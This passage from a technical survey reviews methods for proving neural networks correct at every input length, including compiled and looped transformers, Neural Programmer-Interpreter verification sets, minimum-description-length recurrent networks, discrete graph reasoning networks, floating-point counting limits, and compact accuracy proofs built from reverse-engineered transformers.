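*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) proves a similar result with an even simpler attention rule. Each position forms a search key from bits, and attention returns the value stored at the latest earlier position with exactly the same key, or zero if there is none. For any given word size, such a transformer can run word-RAM programs.

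Brösamle also proves the converse, that a word-RAM can run any transformer of this kind, using a dictionary lookup in place of attention. In principle, someone could then apply methods for verifying ordinary software to a trained network. But the resulting program is about as long as the list of the network's weights, and most of its instructions multiply and add those weights, so the translation doesn't reveal what algorithm the network runs.

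People can also train transformers that use this rule. Brösamle trained language models with up to 834 million parameters, and the larger ones performed about as well as softmax transformers slightly more than half their size. The training uses a smooth approximation that gradually approaches the exact rule. Brösamle's bound on the approximation error grows with input length. With the setting used at the end of training, the bound is as large as the stored values at about 11,000 positions. A proof about the exact rule therefore applies only if the finished network uses that rule and not the approximation.

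For a fixed input length, compilation is easier. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, convert essentially any circuit into a ReLU network by replacing each gate with a small network that computes the same function. The resulting network matches the circuit exactly in computer arithmetic, including when numbers overflow. But a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each input length needs its own circuit and network.

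In *An Algebra of Transformers*, Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) write hand-built transformers as expressions made of basic actions, such as "average over all positions" or "fetch the previous symbol", and simplify them with algebraic rules. They apply this to three known constructions. Two recognise properly nested brackets. The third predicts, at each position, the symbol that followed the previous occurrence of the current symbol, so that ACABDACDCA gives ACCBDBAADC.

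The algebra has a limited role in these correctness proofs. Wang and colleagues first show by direct argument that the attention layers compute the right symbols. They then use the algebra to hide the internal actions and show that the transformer receives an input, emits the output and waits for the next input. The difficult questions about length arise in the direct argument. In the prediction example, the network marks position i of an input of length n with the number i/n, so neighbouring marks differ by only 1/n. As the input grows, the network must make finer comparisons to pick the latest match.

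### A proof for Boolean expressions of any depth

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof for one fixed looped transformer with 280 parameters. The network evaluates expressions made of 1 (true), 0 (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ~ (not). Each pass through the loop evaluates the most deeply nested parts of the expression.

Take ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (~0)), which has depth 2. Dots stand for blank positions:

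```
expression             ( ( 1 ∨ 0 ) ∧ ( ~ 0 ) )
count from the left    1 2 2 2 2 1 1 2 2 2 1 0
count from the right   0 1 2 2 2 2 1 1 2 2 2 1
part of deepest level?   * * * * *   * * * *
after pass 1           ( · · 1 · · ∧ · 1 · · )
after pass 2           · · · · · · 1 · · · · ·
```

A pass has five stages, and Ito and colleagues prove a lemma about each:

1. **Find the deepest parts.** The network counts brackets from both ends, adding 1 when it enters a bracket and subtracting 1 when it leaves. It marks every position where the larger of the two counts equals the maximum for the whole expression. The count from the left misses the closing brackets of the deepest parts and the count from the right misses the opening ones, so using both marks each part in full.
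2. **Separate them.** Each unbroken run of marked positions gets its own number. Here these are (1 ∨ 0) and (~0).
3. **Collect the symbols.** Within each part, attention adds up the operator and its operands at the operator's position. For (1 ∨ 0), the result records one 1, one 0 and one ∨.
4. **Look up the value.** A small per-position network maps this collection to 1 or 0. There are only eight possible collections: three for ∧, three for ∨ and two for ~.
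5. **Replace.** The value goes in the operator's position, the rest of the part becomes blank, and everything outside the marked parts stays unchanged.

Together, the lemmas show that each pass preserves the value of the whole expression and reduces its depth by exactly 1. By induction, if the original depth is d, then after t passes the expression has its original value and depth d − t. After d passes it has depth 0, so only a single 1 or 0 remains, which is the correct answer. The network stops by itself when there are no brackets left. Every finite expression has a finite depth, so the proof covers all lengths.

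The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The input is well formed and has full parentheses. The network counts brackets and would not know how to group 1 ∨ 0 ∧ 0.
- The order of the operands doesn't matter. Stage 3 only adds up symbols, so it would treat 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 alike.
- Attention is hard in the sense that a position either belongs to a part or doesn't. The network doesn't use softmax, so dilution can't occur.
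- The lookup is finite, which requires a limit on the number of operands per operator.
- The counts are exact. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, this holds only up to the limit in the previous section's counting example.

Ito and colleagues trained one component of the otherwise constructed network, the small lookup network in stage 4. This doesn't weaken the proof much, because anyone can check the component on its eight collections and on the blank input it receives at other positions.

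The method suits problems that break into nested parts. Ito and colleagues note that it doesn't directly handle long addition, where a carry may have to pass through every column.

### Training the same architecture

Ito and colleagues also trained this architecture from random weights, using only expressions of depth 1 and 2. The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic modulo 10, and ListOps, which nests list operations such as finding the maximum. Training succeeded in all 10 runs for arithmetic and in 9 of 10 for each of the other tasks. The successful networks then scored 100% on 100 problems at every depth from 3 to 30, the longest of which had 41,389 symbols.

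Ito and colleagues also trained standard looped transformers with softmax attention on the same data. Even those that did well at the training depths scored only 50–61% on Boolean expressions of depth 3, where guessing would score 50%, so the brackets alone don't explain the special architecture's success. That architecture has the bracket counts, the separation into parts and the replacement step built in. Training only has to find which symbols raise and lower the count, which symbols attention should combine, and the lookup table.

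Only part of the proof applies to the learned weights. The learned networks had the same bracket-counting weights as the constructed one, so the lemmas about finding and separating the deepest parts still hold. But their attention weights often differed, and the lemma about collecting symbols was proved for the constructed weights. Ito and colleagues' evidence that the learned networks are correct at greater depths comes from tests.

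For the Boolean networks, a short calculation might complete the proof. In this architecture, what a pass writes at a marked position depends only on the symbol there and the collection of symbols in the same part. The eight possible parts give 34 such combinations, and blank positions add one, so there are 35 cases to check. If the pass always leaves the right value at exactly one position of each part and blanks the rest, the induction also works for the learned network. A network that failed this check might still be correct, but its proof would need a different invariant.

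The check can be this short only because the learned and constructed networks share a design in which each component has a fixed role. In an ordinary transformer, someone would first have to find out which components, if any, play those roles. This step is necessary because training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Liu and colleagues' trained transformers, for example, made errors on the flip-flop task, for which suitable weights exist. Even when a compiled network and a learned one agree in tests, a proof about the compiled weights applies to the learned weights only if someone also proves that the two networks compute the same function.

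## Trained networks that have been proved correct at every length

A few trained networks have complete proofs of correctness at every length. These proofs are about weights found by training, whereas the proof by Ito and colleagues is mostly about constructed weights. Researchers designed each of these networks, or its training, so that a single step involves only a small number of cases, and then checked all of them.

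### Recursion and verification sets

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) uses the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a network that runs a program one instruction at a time. At each step its controller, an LSTM, receives the name of the current subprogram and a few facts about the problem, such as the digits under a set of pointers, but never the whole problem. It then either calls another subprogram or returns from the current one. Ordinary code carries out the basic operations, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer.

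The controller learns from execution traces, which list the correct instruction at every step. In the original traces for addition, the program loops over the columns from right to left, adding each one. The controller's hidden state carries over from each column to the next, so a 1,000-digit sum may produce hidden states that never occur in shorter sums.

Cai and colleagues rewrote the traces so that the program calls itself after each column:

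```
Looping             Recursive
ADD                 ADD
  add column          add column
  move left           move left
  add column          ADD             (hidden state reset to 0)
  move left             add column
  ...                   move left
                        ADD           (hidden state reset to 0)
```

The architecture already reset the hidden state to zero at the start of every call. With recursive traces, this reset clears the hidden state between columns. The carry is preserved because the program has written it on a scratch pad outside the network.

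Each call to ADD now takes a fixed number of steps, so only finitely many sequences of inputs can occur within a call. If V is the set of these sequences, the proof consists of checking that

M(i) = P(i) for every sequence i in V,

where M(i) is the network's next instruction and P(i) is the correct program's. If this holds, the network and the correct program choose the same first instruction, which changes the scratch pad in the same way. They then receive the same inputs and choose the same second instruction. By induction, they agree at every step, however long the numbers are.

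Finding V is the difficult part. It must include every sequence that a valid problem can produce, or the proof has a gap, but it should exclude sequences that can never occur, because the correct program may not define an answer for them. Cai and colleagues start with everything the controller could receive at the beginning of the program. They work out what the correct program would do and what the controller could receive next, and continue until nothing new appears. They then choose a "verification set" of problems that together produce every sequence in V. The proof is complete if the network's traces on these problems match the correct ones.

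For addition, the verification set has 20,181 problems. It covers all combinations of two neighbouring columns, because the pointers move one at a time and briefly point to different columns. There are 20,000 ways to fill two columns with digits and an incoming carry, which presumably accounts for most of the set. In every problem, the two numbers have equal length and no leading zeros, but the researchers note that one could remove both restrictions.

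The other verification sets are much smaller because the controller receives less information. For quicksort, it receives only the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether one number is less than or equal to another. One ten-number array, [8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7], produces every possible sequence of answers. Topological sort, which orders the points of a graph so that every arrow leads forward, needed 73 graphs.

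Recursion also made a large difference in tests. The table below shows the percentage of random arrays that the networks sorted correctly using bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are out of order. The networks were trained on arrays of at most two numbers, and each percentage is based on 30 arrays.

| Network | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
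| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-recursive | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Partly recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The partly recursive version resets the hidden state after each pass through the array but not within a pass, so it still has to handle longer sequences as the array grows. It fails almost as badly as the non-recursive version.

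The proof for bubble sort covers a slightly different network from the one in the table. The original controller receives the two numbers themselves, which makes V much larger. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a variant whose input indicates only which number is larger, and verified it with one ten-element array. This variant also sorted every test array, up to length 70.

For addition, both the looping and the recursive networks got every test sum right, up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive network has been proved correct.

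*Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) reduced the amount of checking by dividing the controller's work between a small core and separate detectors. The core runs only four general patterns, such as "do these things in order" and "repeat until finished". The detectors test yes-or-no conditions on the data, and the core receives only the results. Once the core has passed its checks, each new task requires checking only its detectors.

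Xiao and colleagues report that verifying bubble sort takes 2,078 test inputs with the earlier design and 123 with theirs, but they don't explain how they got these numbers. Cai and colleagues needed only one array for their variant, so the number depends on what the controller receives and on what counts as one test.

Xiao and colleagues also taught both the new and earlier designs something new while keeping each design's core fixed. The new design learned new patterns and still ran all the old ones correctly. The earlier design still had to learn new values for the keys it uses to select programs, and its accuracy on the old programs fell from 100% to 13% or less, so a proof about those programs would no longer have applied.

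### Networks with short descriptions

Instead of controlling what a network remembers, one can look for a network so small that a person can follow everything it does. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched for recurrent networks that minimise

bits needed to describe the network + bits needed to describe the data, given the network's predictions.

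The first term is large if the network memorises its training data, and the second is large if it predicts badly. The network's description includes the number of units, their connections, the function each unit applies and the weights. Each weight is a fraction, so 1/2 takes few bits and 391/1000 takes many more.

Gradient descent can't minimise this sum, because the sum jumps whenever a fraction changes or a connection disappears. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm with a population of 125,000 networks. In each of 25,000 generations, it made random changes to the better networks and discarded the worse ones.

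One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, which have some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After training on 500 strings with n up to 22, the search found a network with one hidden unit, which works as a counter. Each *a* adds 2 to it and a constant input subtracts 1 at every symbol, so the counter goes up by 1 for an *a* and down by 1 for a *b*. Here are its values on "aabb":

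| Symbol read | Counter | Output for *a* | Output for *b* | Output for "end" | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | *a* |
| *a* | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | *a* 70%, *b* 30% |
| *a* | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | *a* 70%, *b* 30% |
| *b* | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | *b* |
| *b* | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

Replacing negative outputs with 0 and scaling the rest to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. The output for "end" is always the same tiny number, so its probability is close to 0 until the other two outputs are both zero, when it becomes 100%.

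The proof for all n has the same structure as the table. After k *a*'s the counter is k, and after k *b*'s it is n − k. The output for *b* is 1 when the counter is positive and 0 when it is zero. The network therefore predicts another *b* until it has read n of them, and then predicts the end. Its probabilities are always within one millionth of the correct ones.

The search also found a network that adds binary numbers. It receives one bit of each number at a time, starting with the lowest, and does three things:

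- it adds the two bits and the stored carry;
- it halves this sum and rounds down to get the new carry;
- it subtracts twice the new carry from the sum to get the output digit.

In the column 1 + 1 with an incoming carry of 1, the sum is 3. Half of this is 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1, and the output digit is 3 − 2 = 1. There are only four possible sums:

| Two bits plus carry | New carry | Output digit |
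| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are correct, and so is the initial stored carry of 0. If the carry into a column is correct, the column's sum is in one of these rows, so the digit and the carry into the next column are correct too. By induction, the network correctly adds binary numbers of every length. For example, to add 11 and 11 (3 + 3), it produces 0 from the rightmost column, 1 from 1 + 1 + 1 in the next column, and 1 from the remaining carry, which gives 110, or 6.

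The imaginary adder in the first section failed because its stored carry shrank a little at each step. Rounding down prevents this by keeping the carry at exactly 0 or 1. Lan and colleagues trained the network on the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20.

They also trained ordinary recurrent networks in 84 configurations on the same tasks. On addition, the best scored 79.4%. On aⁿbⁿ, the best scored 99.8% on the symbols that one can predict with certainty. The test strings had about 520 such symbols on average, so a network that always predicted another *b* and never the end of the string would score about the same.

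Some of the theorems cover only part of the task. For strings of balanced brackets, Lan and colleagues prove that their network never predicts a closing bracket when none is open, and never predicts the end of the string while one is open. The theorem doesn't cover the probabilities of the allowed symbols, and the network gets these wrong. The correct probability of a new opening bracket is always 30%, but in their network it falls as the brackets nest more deeply.

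The search failed on strings with two types of bracket, such as "([])", which require remembering the order of the open brackets and not just their number. Lan and colleagues built a correct network by hand with a description length of 147,804 bits. The search found only an incorrect one, at 148,497 bits, even though they had doubled the number of networks. The correct network had the shorter, and therefore better, description, so the problem was the search and not the measure. They suggest that a partly built memory for bracket order may be useless, which would leave the search with no gradual path to a complete one.

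In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) asked why ordinary training doesn't find exact counters. They trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ with 3,360 combinations of settings, using strings with n up to 21. The best network was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to predict the end one symbol too early because its count had drifted.

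They also built an LSTM by hand that counts correctly. Both networks predicted the training data about equally well, but the faulty one scored better under the usual penalties on large weights, because the hand-built network needs weights as large as 254. The correct network scored better on description length. Better settings or more training might therefore not help if the wrong network scores better on the training objective. This evidence covers only networks close to these two, on one task, so a correct network further away could still score better under the usual penalties.

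### Finite states on graphs

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to run standard algorithms on graphs, which consist of nodes connected by edges. Here the size of the input is the number of nodes. Their network is a transformer in which each node attends only to its neighbours and itself, apart from one extra node connected to all the others. It applies the same layer repeatedly, and every node and edge has a state from a fixed list. One step works as follows:

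1. Each node uses hard attention to select one incoming edge.
2. It receives a message that depends only on the sender's state.
3. The node and edge states change according to their old values and the messages.
4. A separate module updates any numbers, such as distances, by adding, copying or increasing them as the new states direct.

The network receives only a mark on the edge with the best number, such as the smallest distance, and never processes the numbers. Restricting the states to a short list therefore doesn't make the numbers less precise.

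Breadth-first search shows how a correctness proof can work. The algorithm starts at one node and reaches its neighbours, then their neighbours, until it can reach no more. In a simplified version, each node is either "reached" or "unreached", and attention always selects a reached neighbour as the sender if there is one. A node's own state and the sender's state can combine in four ways, and only an unreached node that receives a message from a reached one should change. If the network handles all four combinations correctly, after t steps the reached nodes are exactly those within t edges of the start, on a graph of any size.

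Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use the same kind of argument for their trained networks. Each node receives exactly one message, no matter how many neighbours it has. Its next state therefore depends on a limited number of combinations, and one can test them all, whatever the size of the graph.

They must also show that attention selects the right edge. It should compare states first and use the "best number" mark only to break ties. Because the network learns how to use the mark, it might ignore it or even avoid it for some states. They therefore check, for every pair of states, that the mark increases the attention score. Strictly, one should also check that this increase never outweighs a difference between states, which takes only finitely many more comparisons.

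Rodionov and Prokhorenkova manually checked the state changes of their trained networks and concluded that the networks run the intended algorithms on graphs of every size. They didn't produce a certificate that a proof checker could verify.

The training graphs had at most 16 nodes. In all five runs, the networks made no errors on six tasks, including shortest paths and depth-first search, on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. The better of two earlier networks got 98.5% of the nodes right on breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, but got no graph completely right. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the restriction to a fixed list of states, their network did no better than the earlier ones.

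To get these results, the researchers had to give the network the correct states at every step during training and supply the number of steps to run. They tried training without the intermediate states only on breadth-first search, and the network never achieved a perfect score. The best networks trained this way used their states to label nodes by distance from the start, and they failed at distances beyond the number of labels. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that with only two node states and two edge states, a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would guarantee correctness at every size. As with the test lengths for small automata, a limit on the number of states lets finitely many tests prove correctness.

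### Learning from answers alone

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) has since proved the correctness of networks trained only on final answers. In one experiment, a language model reads statements that one person is another's parent or child, and a small attention network answers questions such as whether one person is an ancestor of another. The attention network keeps three bits for each pair of names in the text. It updates them by checking whether a third person connects the two, and repeats this to follow longer chains.

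The design makes the network easier to check. Bits can turn on but not off, and the network can answer "yes" only if a bit is on. Each trained network amounts to a finite table, and two checks on that table cover inputs with any number of statements. The first shows that the network never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". The second shows that it answers "yes" on every chain it has enough steps to follow.

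All 23 networks from successful training runs passed both checks. For nine of them, the proof checker Lean has also verified the proof. The checks rejected all five networks from unsuccessful runs. One of these answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when it could run for as long as it needed, but it needed two steps for each statement in a chain. With its normal number of steps, it failed on chains of just four statements.

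Mohsenvand extended the second check three times after seeing which networks it missed. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because each extension only added another valid way to prove correctness. But it means that the result of 23 out of 23 doesn't show how often the method would work on new networks.

The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, that the question is about two different people, and that the language model has read the statements correctly. A model with 7 billion parameters misread 2 of 24,192 simple sentences. After training on questions with at most 16 statements, the combined system correctly answered every test question with up to 1,000 statements, while the language model alone scored 44%.

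Reading was much harder in CLUTRR, a collection of family stories written by people. A related network, which also had to learn how family relations combine, got 99% of the stories right when it was given the relations directly. The best version of the system got 65% of the same stories right when it worked from the text. The proofs do not cover this version, which uses scores instead of bits.

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) prove that a training procedure learns to run a large class of graph algorithms without error, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. They train small networks on the individual instructions that each node must follow, average many of these networks and round the result to 0s and 1s.

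The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks and a limit on the number of neighbours per node. The number of networks to average grows slowly with the size of the graph and the number of steps. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any particular finite network is correct at every size.

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Nerem and others about Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm. If a network of a certain type achieves a low enough training loss on specially chosen graphs, it must run the algorithm correctly on graphs of every size. In principle, one could then prove correctness by measuring the loss, but training isn't guaranteed to reach that level. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) also points out that an earlier analysis limited to Bellman–Ford relies on a penalty that isn't differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can't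 minimise it directly.

### What made the proofs possible

All these proofs reduce a network's behaviour on inputs of every length to a short list of cases for one step or one call. The networks also avoid accumulating small errors, either by resetting their memory or by storing exact values. They are also small, or receive so little information at each step that all the cases can be listed.

| Work | What the proof checks | What training required | What the proof takes as given |
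| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | input sequences within one call | the correct instruction at every step | the scratch pad, pointers and call stack |
| Lan and colleagues (2021) | one update of a few units | a genetic search | exact arithmetic |
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | combinations of node and edge states | the correct states at every step | arithmetic on distances, the number of steps |
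| Mohsenvand | a table of bits for pairs of names | yes-or-no answers | the language model's reading |

Step-by-step supervision is a serious limitation, because anyone who can supply every correct step already has a program for the task, and running that program would usually be simpler. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Mohsenvand requires such supervision, but Lan and colleagues' genetic search has already failed on two types of bracket, and Mohsenvand's network does work proportional to the cube of the number of items at every step.

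Ordinary code outside the network also carries out much of the algorithm. In quicksort, for example, this code compares the numbers, stores the array and tracks which parts still need sorting, while the network learns only when to call each operation. The proof is valid for the whole system if that code is correct, but calling the system "a network that sorts" would overstate what the proof shows about what the network has learned.

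None of these methods directly applies to an ordinary language model, which has a huge number of possible internal values and no separate, exact memory. Automatic tools could help to check more cases or find invariants, but the network's steps would still have to fall into a manageable number of cases.

### Exact numbers and computer numbers

The theorem about the aⁿbⁿ network is true for real numbers but false for the same network in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. In that arithmetic, a counter that goes up by 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216, as in the counting example in the section on verification tools.

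If the string has 16,777,217 *a*'s, the counter stops at 16,777,216. Counting down works normally, so the counter reaches zero after 16,777,216 *b*'s, and the network predicts the end of the string one *b* too early. With 64-bit numbers, the same failure occurs only after about 9 × 10¹⁵ *a*'s.

A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits cannot solve this problem. It has finitely many possible states, so two different numbers of *a*'s must eventually lead to the same state. From then on, the network makes the same predictions for both strings, although they need different numbers of *b*'s. One can prove such a network correct only up to some maximum length.

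The binary adder doesn't have this problem because it computes only with the numbers 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2, 2 and 3 and their negatives, all of which a computer represents exactly. Its theorem therefore holds for the real program at every length, provided something else stores or transmits the digits.

Another of Lan and colleagues' networks, which handles strings with equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, could fail much earlier than the aⁿbⁿ counter. Its counter moves in thirds, which binary arithmetic can't represent exactly. Just before the last *c*, the output for "end" should be exactly 0, and the only positive output is a constant 0.0000003 for *c*. If rounding errors raised the output for "end" to 0.000001, the network would assign a probability of about 77% to the string ending one symbol too early. This did not happen in tests up to n = 1,023, but the theorem doesn't rule it out for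 longer strings.

Rounding can also help. The LSTM that Lan, Chemla and Katzir built by hand multiplies its counter at each symbol by a number about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ less than 1. In exact arithmetic the counter would shrink very slowly, but on a computer the number rounds to exactly 1, so the counter doesn't shrink. The counter still can't go beyond 16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic.

The proofs by Cai and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties because they consist of running the actual network. Each call starts from the same hidden state, so the same inputs produce the same calculation, including its rounding errors. If the verification set covers every sequence and the computer gives reproducible results, the controller will always choose the correct instruction. Testing all combinations of states in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks has the same advantage. But their separate module still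 adds distances, and with floating-point numbers it could misorder two nearly equal routes, as an ordinary shortest-path program could.

For networks that do need to count, one can either store the count as an integer of unlimited size or include a maximum length in the theorem. A system such as TorchLean, which can represent 32-bit rounding explicitly, could be used to state and prove a theorem with a maximum length about the arithmetic the computer actually uses.

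## Accuracy proofs from reverse-engineered transformers

Ordinary training rarely produces a network whose steps fall into a short list of cases. To prove anything about a network without this structure, short of trying every input, researchers must first work out from its weights how it computes its answers. This work, called reverse engineering or mechanistic interpretability, usually yields an informal explanation supported by experiments on a sample of inputs.

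Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of how reverse-engineered transformers work into proofs about their accuracy. Each proof gives a lower bound on a trained network's average accuracy over inputs of one fixed length, and takes far less computation than running the network on every input. The proofs do not establish correctness on every input.

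### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had a single attention layer and no per-position functions. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and training used 384,000 random ones. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

All the networks work in much the same way. Attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.44. The layer then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 10, 40, 42, 7, the number 42 gets about 92% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the answer is 42. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

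Other parts of the network seem to matter little. Removing the effect of position on attention, for example, changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

To get from this explanation to a proof, Gross and colleagues needed two things:

- a program that takes the weights of any network with this architecture and computes a number;
- a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's accuracy.

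Running the program on a particular network then gives a proved bound for that network. The explanation helps researchers design a program that is fast and still gives a good bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound may be uselessly low, but it will still be true.

The program must also allow for everything that the explanation leaves out. For a proof, Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values do the most harm, whereas researchers running ordinary experiments often switch such parts off or replace them with an average. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 10 points ahead of every other answer. If the program can prove that the unexplained parts reduce this lead by at most 4 points, the network must be right. If the smallest limit it can prove is 12 points, it counts the input as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

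### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the input 12, 50, 31, 7, the numbers 12 and 31 both draw weight away from 50, and one does more harm than the other. Replacing the less harmful number with a copy of the more harmful one can only make a mistake more likely, so it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7, including other orders that keep the 7 last. These inputs contain at most three different numbers, so there are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations to consider. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

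Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking all these combinations by covering two numbers at a time and using the worst case for the third. The resulting bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of the network contributes y points and another contributes about −y, where y can be anything from −10 to 10. The total is always about 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −20. The researchers reduce this problem by moving the predictable share of one part's contribution into the other's before taking the minimums.

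| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the predictable share | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

These figures are averages over the 151 networks. At this size, the last proof takes no less compute than the other sub-cubic ones, but its treatment of attention would scale better to larger networks.

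Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on related tasks, including finding the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and showed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Why unexplained errors compound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Almost all of the result follows a pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left a remainder that looks like noise. They asked how much this remainder could change the difference between two numbers' scores.

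| How they bounded the remainder | Largest possible change in points |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply the matrices and look | 2 |
| Multiply them, then use only the most the product can stretch a vector | 12 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 47 |
| Multiply together a cruder measure of each matrix's size | 2,670 |

On this scale, adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7 points, and the full range from 0 to 63 spans about 440 points. A remainder bounded by 2 is therefore too small to reverse a comparison, but one bounded only by 2,670 could reverse any of them.

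The bounds grow because they multiply together the worst cases of the individual matrices. The total error would be that large only if the most harmful output of one matrix were also the most harmful input to the next. These directions don't line up in the trained networks, but the researchers know of no explanation for this that would let them skip multiplying the matrices. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why noise doesn't build up. As one option, they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, though the result would no longer be a guarantee.

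### Other tasks and larger networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. They used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network. This version is symmetric, so the right answer outscores the others by the same margin on every input, and one run is enough to find that margin. They then bounded how far the real network's output could be from the idealised one. On any input where the margin exceeds this distance, the real network is right.

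All 100 networks were perfectly accurate. The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. It proved nothing for roughly half. Closer inspection showed that many of those networks differed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the expected units. A rival explanation from earlier work gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

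In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the per-position functions that the maximum-finding networks lack. Their networks add numbers modulo 59 using the "Pizza" algorithm from the first section. Earlier researchers had listed the per-position function's outputs to find out what it computes. Yip and colleagues explained how it computes this, with its 512 units acting like thin rectangles that together approximate the area under a curve. They could bound the approximation error from the widths of the rectangles, without going through all 3,481 inputs.

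In the main example, the proved bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds show that the function computes something close to the curve's area, but they cover only one part of the calculation and do not give a figure for the network's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct them automatically for language models. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the internal values of many layers in terms of one shared list of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer as follows:

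error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the error bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error from one layer.

For the language models in that work, the bounds were too large to prove anything about a whole model, but they were informative within a single per-position layer. Some of the error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. In a model with 33 million parameters, special training of the crosscoder raised the largest feature's average share of the input to each unit from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder then described the model's internal values about 20% less accurately.

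In larger models, inaccurate explanations can be an obstacle as well as loose bounds. Ladner and Althoff compared GPT-2 with simpler networks and found that the match was worse in later layers. Their proved bounds on the difference rose with depth, but so did the largest differences they could find, so the explanation itself was part of the problem. Further training to make the simpler networks easier to verify cut the proved bound for one layer by about 90%.

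*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) limits its claim to a small circuit taken from a transformer and a stated set of inputs. It uses an automatic solver to check whether the circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on every input in that set, and does not attempt to verify whole language models. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described both compact proofs and a related method for finding circuits with guarantees as limited to small models.

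### Measuring an explanation or guaranteeing a result

Gross and colleagues present their approach mainly as a way to measure how well someone understands a network. A better explanation should allow a higher bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider this promising because it tests both accuracy and simplicity, but note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

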